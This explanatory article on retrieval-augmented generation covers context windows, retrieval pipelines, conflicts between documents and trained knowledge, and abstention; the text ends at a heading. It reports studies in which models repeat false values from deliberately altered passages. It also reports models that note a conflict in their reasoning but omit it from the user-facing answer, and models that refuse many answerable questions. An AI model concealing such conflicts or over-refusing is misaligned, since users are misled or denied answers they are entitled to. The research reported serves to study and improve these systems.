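# Retrieval-augmented generation and the context window: why retrieval quality is a safety and debugging concern

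## What is in a model's context window, and how does retrieval fill it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system looks through a collection of texts, such as a company's manuals or the public web, and adds some passages to a language model's input along with the user's question. The model then writes its answer from those passages and from what it learned in training. Engineers use RAG so that a model can answer questions about recent events and private documents, and can cite a source. But the answer then depends on the search. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model can write a fluent, confident answer that is wrong, and someone who reads only the answer may have no way to tell.

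### Weights and context

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. The model picks up facts in the process, because it cannot predict well what follows "The Louvre is in" without somehow encoding where the Louvre is. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, that such facts seem to be stored in the connections of the network's very large feedforward layers. This store is usually called parametric memory, because "parameter" is another word for weight. A closed-book answer is one the model gives from parametric memory, without retrieved text.

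RAG is meant to fix several problems with closed-book answers. Models make things up, often in the same confident tone as their correct answers. Jurafsky and Martin cite 2024 work by Dahl and colleagues in which the models of that time invented 69% to 88% of their answers to legal questions, such as questions about particular cases. A model's weights also contain nothing about events after training ended, or about private emails and internal manuals that were never in the training data.

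The other source is the text in front of the model. *Context windows*, documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. This includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation, attached documents, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and whatever those tools return. Several Claude models have room for a million tokens, which Anthropic's tutorial for ordinary users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The application sends the whole window again at every turn, so the model receives the conversation as one growing text.

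Users see only part of the text in a model's context window. In September 2026 the software developer Simon Willison published Claude's description of its window. According to that description, blocks on memory, past chats, web search and file creation follow the core prompt when those features are on. Retrieved context is the part of the window that a search system supplies.

In symbols, what the model computes is

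p(answer | question, context)

where the bar means "given". Since the model writes one token at a time, this probability is a product. For an answer made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, with question q and context C, it is

p(x₁ | q, C) × p(x₂ | q, C, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | q, C, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The weights do not appear to the right of the bar because they determine the function p itself. Changing either the weights or the window changes the probabilities. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot how long they have to return an item. The weights hold nothing about this shop, so in a closed-book answer the probability spreads over the periods that shops commonly offer. If the shop's returns policy is in the window, most of the probability should move to the period stated there, whether or not it is correct, because nothing in the formula checks it.

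### The 2020 system

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, written at Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University. They joined a text generator with 400 million weights to a search index of Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words. People can read and edit such an index directly, which nobody can do with weights. For a question x and an answer y, the simpler of their two versions computes

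p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top few retrieved passages z. The system takes the retriever's probability for each passage, multiplies it by the generator's probability for the answer given that passage, and adds up the results. A passage that misses the cut contributes nothing at all. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, this version matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best closed-book model in the comparison, with about 11 billion weights, managed 36.6%.

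A smaller experiment in the same paper shows more clearly what determines an answer. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from one date or the other. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the dates did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. Lewis and colleagues present this as an advantage, since swapping the index updates the system without retraining. It also means that an outdated index can produce outdated answers. With an index two years out of date, the system rarely named the current leader, and for 70% of the positions it named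 whoever had held the post in 2016. The experiment used one question template and a model trained to use retrieved passages, so the size of the effect may not carry over to present models.

The system still used its parametric memory, the knowledge stored in its weights. On Natural Questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. When it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied on a particular passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but depended little on any passage to finish it because the weights already held the rest of the title.

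### From document to answer

Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and the generator together. Most builders now take a finished model, leave its weights unchanged and paste the passages into its prompt. Tang, Li and colleagues at Peking University call this the default in their survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026). It works with any model that accepts a longer prompt. The shop, its documents and its numbers are invented to illustrate the steps. Its collection holds a 2023 returns policy that allows 30 days, a 2026 policy that replaced it and allows 14, and a page about shipping.

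Before any customer asks a question, an indexing program splits the documents into chunks, the units that the system will store and retrieve. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested chunks of 80 to 140 tokens, roughly a paragraph. Splitting at a fixed length is fast, but it can cut a thought in half, so an answer can be lost before any search runs. The study therefore recorded whether the correct answer was still intact after the split for each chunk size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends splitting at sentences or sections, letting neighboring chunks overlap a little, and storing timestamps and authorship with the text as metadata.

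Next, an embedding model, a separate network, turns each chunk into an embedding: a list of numbers (384 of them in the chunk-size study) that represents the text. Its training places texts with similar meanings close together. When the customer's question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the retriever compares the question's list q with each chunk's list d. The common measure is cosine similarity:

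score(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their directions matter. Lists that point the same way score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. With invented embeddings of two numbers in place of 384, and (1, 0) for the question, the shop's collection comes out like this:

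| Chunk | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Returns policy, 2023 (30 days) | (0.86, 0.51) | 0.86 |
| Returns policy, 2026 (14 days) | (0.83, 0.56) | 0.83 |
| Shipping page | (0.55, 0.84) | 0.55 |

The retriever passes on the k chunks with the highest scores. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call this selection the primary decision-making component of a RAG system. Many systems also run a keyword search, usually BM25, which scores the words that the question and chunk share and gives rare words more weight. Keyword search misses paraphrases but is often more reliable for names, identifiers and code, so the two methods tend to fail in different cases. Tang and colleagues describe the combination as a robust default.

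A reranker may then reorder the candidates. The retriever is fast but coarse because it embeds the chunks in advance, without the question. A stronger reranker processes the question and a chunk together, which is more accurate but far too slow for a whole collection, so it handles only the top of the list. A weak reranker may change very little. *A Systems-Level Analysis* reranked by embedding similarity again and measured a limited effect, as expected when the second signal nearly repeats the first. Even a good reranker only scores how relevant a chunk is to the question, and both of the shop's policies are relevant.

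The program then assembles the prompt. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a template that opens with an instruction to answer from the context that follows, then has a slot for five retrieved chunks and a slot for the question. The completed prompt goes to GPT-5. The template has no slot for the chunks' scores, so a generator working from such a prompt gets no indication that a chunk was selected by a narrow margin or that there was a runner-up.

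The last step is generation, the only one that the language model itself performs. Jurafsky and Martin acknowledge that in the basic method, the builder gives the model the passages and hopes it will work out which ones are useful.

The shop's programmer has set k to 1, so the retriever returns only the 2023 policy, which scores 0.03 higher than the 2026 policy. The model then tells the customer that they have 30 days to return the item. The current limit is 14 days, so a customer who returns it on day 20 is six days late. The answer is false even though it has perfect faithfulness, meaning that the retrieved context fully supports it. No component malfunctioned, since the retriever was built to find text that resembles the question and the 2023 policy does.

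The score measures the angle between two lists of numbers and has no term for truth, date or authority. A policy and its replacement use nearly the same words, so they score nearly the same, and a small difference in phrasing can determine which ranks first. A date in a chunk's text may shift its embedding slightly, as any other words would, but a timestamp in the metadata affects the ranking only if someone writes a rule that uses it. Setting k to 2 would bring both policies into the window, and the answer would then depend on how the model handles the contradiction between them.

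### Searching again, and keeping notes

Tang and colleagues point out that a pipeline that searches once cannot recover from a bad first query. In agentic retrieval, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. A program that always searches three times is still a fixed pipeline, because its designer chose the steps in advance. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that keep only file paths, stored queries and links in the window and load the contents when a task needs them. The agent can then use file names and timestamps as clues. An agent that retrieved a page headed "Returns policy 2023" could look for a newer one, but it could also accept the page's 30-day figure and stop. Either way, agentic retrieval is slower and costs more than a single search.

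Stored memory also fills the window. Anthropic's tutorial on context describes notes that Claude writes during one conversation and that the application inserts at the start of a later one. When a conversation nears the window's limit, the application can also ask the model for a summary and replace the full text with it. This step, called compaction, may drop details. Neither method changes the model's weights. Notes and summaries are more text that the model conditions on, so a mistake in one enters the context just as a bad search result does.

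### The window as a working worldview

According to the same tutorial, all of Claude's information about the world comes from either training or the current context. For example, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a system prompt published on November 9, 2026, gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. It also includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. According to the prompt, Claude knows of this "only from this notice". With neither the notice nor a search tool, the model would have no way to confirm that the suspension took place. The current date is also text in the context, filled in by a program.

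In this sense, one can call the context window the model's working worldview, since it is the only source for anything the weights do not hold. Whatever the search leaves out cannot influence the model during the session. The shop's 14-day policy was in the index, but it ranked one place too low to be retrieved, so it had no effect on the answer. When debugging, it therefore makes sense to check what was in the window before blaming the model. Anthropic's tutorial attributes most incorrect output to missing, incorrect or low-quality context, though it gives no figures for that.

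Comparing a context window to a person's worldview is an analogy, and parts of it could be wrong. A person's worldview is usually consistent, while a window can hold two policies that contradict each other. People also use their worldview without having to look it up, whereas a model may fail to use a passage that is in its context. The model's weights also hold a picture of the world, which may disagree with the window. If the analogy is right, replacing a document should change the model's answer even where the weights hold a different one, and a model should be unable to answer a question about a private document when its window lacks the answer.

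## When a document contradicts what the model learned, which does it follow?

If the worldview analogy holds, a model should follow a retrieved document over what it learned in training. Researchers call a contradiction between the two a knowledge conflict, a term that also covers contradictions between retrieved passages. Early experiments on conflicts between documents and training gave nearly opposite results.

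### Two results that seemed to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. For example, they took the question of whom the United States fought in World War I, with a passage that contains the answer, and changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and counted how often it still gave the old answer. Their measure, the memorization ratio, is

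M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

where pₒ is the share of replies that give the original answer and pₛ the share that give the substitute. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, sums up the result as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time. The ratio varied widely, though. One model scored 29.5% on the questions it had trained on and 1.5% on questions whose answers were absent from its training set. On familiar questions the ratio also rose with size, from under 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Longpre and colleagues had trained these models themselves, and the training mattered: when they added passages with swapped names to it, the 29.5% fell to 2.6%.

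In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that swapped names were too easy to detect. For example, when given the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still answered Washington. So they had ChatGPT write passages from scratch in support of a different answer, including one that calls Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and describes its royal palace and museums. When every passage in the context window contradicted the answer it had learned in training, ChatGPT kept that answer only 3.7% of the time. This matches the 96% that Jeripity Venkata contrasts with the 47%. GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9% of the time and Google's PaLM 2 15.8%.

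Xie and colleagues tried both kinds of passage on the same models, so the way a passage is written must explain much of the gap. A later replication supports this. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. When they replaced the bare sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the false answer rose in every model, by a median of 0.19. Coherence may not be the whole explanation, because in Pythia, a family of open research models, putting unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question had a similar effect. In other families, the same text often had the opposite effect.

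The 96% includes cases where ChatGPT was right to follow the passage it was given, so the figure is not an error rate. ChatGPT's closed-book answers in that experiment were wrong about as often as they were right, and when an answer was wrong, Xie and colleagues wrote the contradicting passage to support the correct one.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models follow a document when it is wrong and when the model's own answer, given without the document, is wrong. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, each with a document, and altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both followed the document 90% of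 the time. Claude Opus was therefore much better than GPT-4o at rejecting wrong documents, without making less use of correct ones. Ignoring every document would also cause many errors. On recent news, GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions correctly without a document and 97% with a correct one.

### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier researchers had been comparing different situations, or regimes. In single-source updating, the model receives a document and a question, and nothing in the context window triggers its trained answer. The document's coherence matters most in this regime. In competitive integration, the trained answer competes with the document, and the outcome depends mainly on how firmly the model learned the fact. In task-appropriate selection, the prompt specifies which source the model should use.

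To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects such as people, films and books, and made 9,970 calls to five models. The contradicting document was a single sentence of the form "The director of X is Y", where Y was the wrong person. In the lone-document condition, the prompt was that sentence followed by the question. In the committed condition, the model first answered the question on its own, and in the next turn was told that a new source disagreed, given the sentence and asked again. A smaller test on 100 of the questions varied the instruction, telling the model either to answer only from the document or to use its own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

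The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | Lone document | After its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

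Instructing the models to use their own knowledge made the largest difference. With the same false sentence in the window, GPT-5.5 went from always following it to following it 6% of the time. Gemini kept following the document even after it had given its own answer. The low figure in the last column shows that it could do otherwise and deferred to the document by default. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek and Llama, responded much less to the instruction.

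The drop after the model has answered is harder to interpret. The model's first answer is also in the window, so the committed condition partly compares one piece of context with another. The follow-up prompt also mentioned a disagreement, while the lone-document prompt did not. Still, it seems to matter that the model itself wrote the earlier answer. When Jeripity Venkata instead put the answer in the user's message, in the form "You said…", GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time.

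The high figures have two other limits. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so the false sentence often replaced a wrong answer or a guess. Every document was one blunt sentence, so the experiment did not test the claim about coherence, which is based on the comparison with the older studies.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, controlled for guessing by using questions from psychology, economics and health that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, reliably answered correctly on their own. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models still gave up their correct answers for the article's in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 did so less often than the other three.

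### Why well-known facts are harder to override

In the committed condition, the models followed the document less often when the fact was more famous. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 95% of the time for the most obscure group and 71% for the most famous. For Llama, the figures were 85% and 54%. Across the five models, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%.

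A fact about a famous subject appears more often in training data, so training adjusts the weights toward it again and again, and the model gives it a higher probability. Bayes' rule shows why that should matter. Suppose the weights give probability m to the model's own answer and d to the document's answer, and that reading the document multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by K. K is large for a source that is rarely wrong. The document's answer comes out ahead when

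K × d / m > 1

In an invented example, a famous film has m = 0.95 for its real director and d = 0.001 for the name in the document, so K would have to exceed 950 to change the model's answer. For an obscure film with m = 0.3 and d = 0.02, K would only have to exceed 15. A document with a K of 100 would change the answer about the obscure film but not the famous one.

Models don't necessarily calculate anything like this, but Wu and colleagues found two patterns that fit it. First, models adopted the document's answer less often when they had given their own closed-book answer a higher probability. Adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point increase in that probability, depending on the subject. Second, models adopted wildly wrong values less often than slightly wrong ones. For example, the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered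 20 mg without a document, adopted 45 mg from an altered document, and went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. A model is therefore more likely to repeat a false value that is close to the truth, and a reader is also less likely to notice it.

The lone-document results do not fit the formula as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence for 98.7% of the most famous subjects, and the K needed to explain this seems too large for one unsourced sentence. A more natural reading is that the model treats the sentence as a premise of the question, as a student does with an odd assumption in an exam. Llama was the exception, rejecting more than a quarter of the false sentences about famous subjects. A few of those sentences were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

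The effect of fame does not appear in every model. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how often a country appears in training data from how often its name appears in ordinary text, and found the expected pattern in 17 of their 31 models. The pattern disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their frequency measure did not match Qwen's training data.

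*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that whether a fact changes over time was a better predictor than popularity of whether a model followed an altered document. In tests by Augenstein's group, altered documents changed the models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. This is a problem for RAG, which is supposed to update the facts that change. Jeripity Venkata tried a similar measure, the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, and found that it had no predictive value once popularity was taken into account. PopQA consists mostly of stable facts, such as who wrote a book, so both results may be right for their own kind of question.

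### What "answer only from the context" does

Builders of RAG systems commonly tell the model to answer from the retrieved passages, to stop it from making things up. This also changes the question from "Who directed this film?" to "According to this document, who directed this film?" The model can draw on anything it learned about the film to answer the first question, but the correct answer to the second is whatever name the document gives. A model that follows the instruction perfectly will therefore repeat the document's errors.

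*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the effect of altered passages on a system small enough to run on a laptop. The generator was Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The retriever supplied three passages for each question, and the prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" or else reply "Not enough information". Before the passages reached the model, a program tried to alter up to three of them by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a "not". One edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. The test used 37 distinct questions, some of them repeated, and ran each one many times with different edits.

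| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers that repeat a false value | Answers that decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The "lost" column counts only questions that the system answered correctly from clean passages, while the other columns cover all runs. With all three passages altered, the model declined to answer far more often than it repeated the falsehood, so a lost answer was usually a refusal. However, 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false value also declined to commit, so a refusal does not show that the model rejected the false value.

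The rise across the rows is clear, but the individual percentages are rough. With 37 questions, the 95% interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92%. The rows also cover somewhat different questions, because the program could alter a passage only if it found a suitable name, number or verb in it, so some questions ended up in the top row more often than others. That may be why the model declined 31.3% of the time in that row but only 12.2% of the time in a separate run with clean passages.

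Fasolino also ran two controls. In the first, the model received no passages and was told to use its own knowledge. It answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.6% when it had clean retrieved passages. Retrieval made it slightly worse on these questions, mostly where the search had failed to find the answer. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without any context and "Not enough information" with the retrieved passages. In the second control, the passages were true but off topic, and the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though its parametric memory held most of the answers. Fasolino concludes that, under the instruction given with the passages, context replaces parametric knowledge rather than competing with it.

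The experiment tested one compressed 8B model with one retriever on questions about famous subjects, and automatic rules scored the answers, so the exact rates will differ elsewhere. But the central finding, that the instruction stops the model from answering from parametric memory, also appears in Jeripity Venkata's results, where all five much larger models followed the false sentence when told to use only the document. Those results don't show whether the larger models would also decline every question when the passages are irrelevant, because Jeripity Venkata always supplied a sentence that answered the question.

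A looser prompt makes the model rely more on parametric memory. Wu and colleagues tried a prompt that told GPT-4 to consider the document but use its own judgment, and it adopted the document's answer less often than under a strict prompt, especially where it was confident. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, though that study did not test this against an attacker. However, the model's own knowledge may be wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of men's soccer, where Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final should follow a document about it, but a prompt that favors the model's own knowledge makes this less likely.

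Wu and colleagues also tried to settle conflicts without relying on the prompt. Their method has the model answer once with the document and once without it, then keeps the answer whose probability is higher relative to the model's usual probability for answers of that kind. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the share of cases in which it wrongly kept its trained answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

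Small differences in wording can affect whether a model follows the document or its memory as much as an explicit instruction does. Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the form of the question, for example from a question-and-answer format to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of…" for the model to complete. This shifted the rate of memorized answers in Qwen3-14B by 95 percentage points. A builder who tests one prompt therefore learns little about how the model will behave with another.

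### Whether the model reports the conflict

A conflict does less harm if the model mentions it. Luo and colleagues asked their five models to justify each answer briefly, and only about a third of the responses pointed out that the document contradicted what the model had learned. The psychology articles misled the models most often, and the models flagged them least often. In another test, the models used the false documents for realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

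Sometimes a model noted the conflict in its reasoning but left it out of the answer. Luo and colleagues saw this in Gemini 3.5 Flash and in the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many chat applications hide the reasoning by default, so the user wouldn't see the warning. None of the tests used a system prompt, and one that told the model to report contradictions might help. It might also produce false alarms, since the models occasionally flagged a conflict in correct documents.

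Researchers constructed the conflicts in all of these experiments. Augenstein's group compared such test sets with passages that a search had retrieved for real claims, and found that direct conflicts were rare among the retrieved passages. The constructed sets also exaggerated how often models reject their context. The percentages above therefore measure how models respond once a conflict is in the window, but can't be used to estimate how often a deployed system encounters one.

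### Inside the network

All of these models are transformers, which process text in layers. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to it in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so a head can copy "London" from a retrieved sentence to the point where the model is about to answer. Feedforward layers work on one token at a time and add what the weights associate with it, such as "Warsaw" when the list represents the capital of Poland. The final list includes both contributions and determines the probabilities of the next token, so the document's answer competes with the one from memory.

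Fouilhé and colleagues tracked this competition with a method called the logit lens, which converts the list at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. At layer ℓ they calculated

Δ(ℓ) = log P(document's answer) − log P(memorized answer)

The value is positive when the document's answer scores higher than the learned one. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

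*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) traced the competition to particular attention heads in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Context heads copy the answer from the passage, and memory heads pass along the answer recalled from training. Pruning one kind of head steers the model toward the other source. When the prompt contained two passages, one that agreed with the model's memory and one that did not, the model gave the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time. In those cases it copied the answer from the agreeing passage instead of recalling it. Xie and colleagues had seen a milder form of this preference in larger models. GPT-4 gave its trained answer 9% of the time when all the evidence contradicted it, and 65% of the time when one passage agreed with it and one contradicted it.

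*ReDeEP* (2024) used similar parts of the network to detect hallucinations in RAG, meaning answers that the retrieved passages do not support. In hallucinated answers, the feedforward layers added more from parametric memory and the copying heads used the passage less well than in cases where the model already knew the truth. To correct this, the method strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feedforward layers. This helps when the passage is right, but it would push the model further toward the error when the passage is false, like the one that placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid.

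Later work found that this division between heads is not stable. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same component contributes to both context and memory, which it calls "superposition". According to Fouilhé and colleagues, who summarize that research, a slight change in the conflict can turn a context head into a memory head, and the effects of changing several heads do not simply add up. Switching off a head that favored the document in one test may therefore do nothing in the next, or have the opposite effect. The 2025 paper's method, JuICE, runs the model twice to work around this and steered models more reliably across 11 datasets. It needs access to the network's internals, so a builder using a closed model can change only the prompt and the documents.

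## What does the model do when the retrieved passages do not contain the answer?

In most of the conflict experiments, the document contained an answer, right or wrong. A search can also return passages that discuss the right subject but leave out the fact the user asked for. The retriever does not flag this, because it returns its top k chunks however low they score. The model can then answer from parametric memory, guess, or abstain, meaning decline to answer because the evidence is not good enough.

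### Relevant, sufficient and true

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, defined what the passages need to contain. For a question Q and a context C:

C is sufficient for Q if and only if, given the information in C, some A′ is a plausible answer to Q

"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. Relevance is a weaker condition than sufficiency. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) illustrates this with the question of when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth, 1969. Together they are sufficient. If the search replaces the second passage with one about the film's awards, both passages are still relevant, but a reader can't work out the year from them.

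Sufficient context can also be false. If the second passage gave the year as 1959, the context would still be sufficient, but for a wrong answer. The shop's 2023 returns policy is also sufficient for a wrong answer. The definition deliberately does not depend on the true answer, so that a program can check sufficiency while a system is running, when the true answer is not available.

Contradictory or ambiguous passages count as insufficient unless the context also resolves the contradiction or ambiguity. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would establish it. If the shop's retriever returned both policies, the context would be insufficient unless the text also showed which one applies.

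Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example so that it could label questions in bulk. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. They then ran it on three sets of questions: FreshQA, whose answers can change over time, and HotpotQA and Musique, which often require combining several facts. The context was sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, where people had picked the source pages, but for only 45% in Musique, although its passages came with the dataset.

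### Wrong answers in place of abstentions

The models in that study date from 2024, so their error rates are out of date. Retrieved text made them abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of the questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Part of that drop is intended, since many of the passages contained the answer. But the models also answered when the passages didn't contain enough information. The table shows how they responded to the 115 hand-labeled cases, in percent.

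| Model | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 | 25.4 |

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a Google summary of the same research, gives a more dramatic figure. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The two percentages probably don't cover the same questions. In the paper's breakdowns, the no-context results cover every question in a set, while the insufficient-context results cover only those whose passages fell short, which may be harder. The passages may therefore account for only part of the increase.

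On the three larger sets, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to parametric memory. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could get right by chance, and in other cases the passages supplied one step of a multi-step answer and the model supplied the rest from memory. A rule that forbids answering without sufficient context would prevent these correct answers.

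Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, instructed Gemini 1.5 Pro to reply that it had not found the answer if the pages did not contain it. The model still gave a false answer 54.3% of the time, and adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt did not improve the result significantly.

### Near misses are harder than plain gaps

Results from 2026 range from almost perfect to very poor. In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognized insufficient context in more than 99% of cases, and GPT-5 nano did so in 94%. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but they still answered between 40% and 99.3% of those questions. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Setiawan gave a similar instruction to three small models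 (3.8 to 8 billion weights), and they answered 1% or fewer.

The passages are a likely explanation for the last two results. Setiawan replaced all the supporting passages with others that lacked the answer. Chen and colleagues often left part of the evidence in place, as in the *Parasite* example, so the context looked nearly complete. The format may also have helped Setiawan's models, which had to fill in a separate field that said either "answer" or "abstain". Model size can't explain the results, because some of the models that Chen and colleagues tested were much larger than Setiawan's.

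Other work also suggests that models struggle most with passages that nearly answer the question. According to *CLADE* (2026), an accurate passage that narrows down the answer without settling it is enough to stop models from abstaining. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) introduced six kinds of defect into questions that models could otherwise answer. Models usually recognized that information was missing, but they almost never gave the correct refusal when the passage had the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income. The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several. A refusal counted only if the model also named the right defect, so the models declined more often than these figures suggest. Extra reasoning barely helped Claude Sonnet 4, the only model tested with it.

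The type of search also affects how often the model declines to answer. For *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), experimenters deleted the supporting passages from the collections a model searched. With a hybrid search, the model declined 76.7% of the questions and answered 12.8% wrongly. With a search that matches exact combinations of words, it declined 82.8% and answered 8.3% wrongly. The paper's explanation is that repeated failures in a word search are a clear sign that the evidence is absent, while a hybrid search may still return something related.

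Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested commercial products with 1,000 questions and a collection of 1,000 web documents. The collection did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions. They asked each question three times, so each product had 54 chances to decline. CustomGPT.ai's product, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 9 times. OpenAI's, running on GPT-5.4, answered 12 times, and Google's, running on Gemini 3 Flash, answered 53 times. Eighteen questions are too few to show whether CustomGPT.ai's product declines more reliably than OpenAI's. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but the difference in prompts did not favor its product, since the OpenAI and Google products received an instruction to decline and CustomGPT.ai's did not.

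Thirty-three of Google's 53 answers were correct, presumably from parametric memory, and an ordinary accuracy test would count them as successes. Answering when the retrieved passages lack the answer would produce far more errors on a company's private documents, where parametric memory is little help.

A model can avoid unsupported answers by refusing more often, but then it also refuses questions that the passages do answer. Muhamed and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused with one document, but refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was especially good at declining when evidence was missing or contradictory, but it also refused 25.9% of the answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

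### How much a model's confidence means

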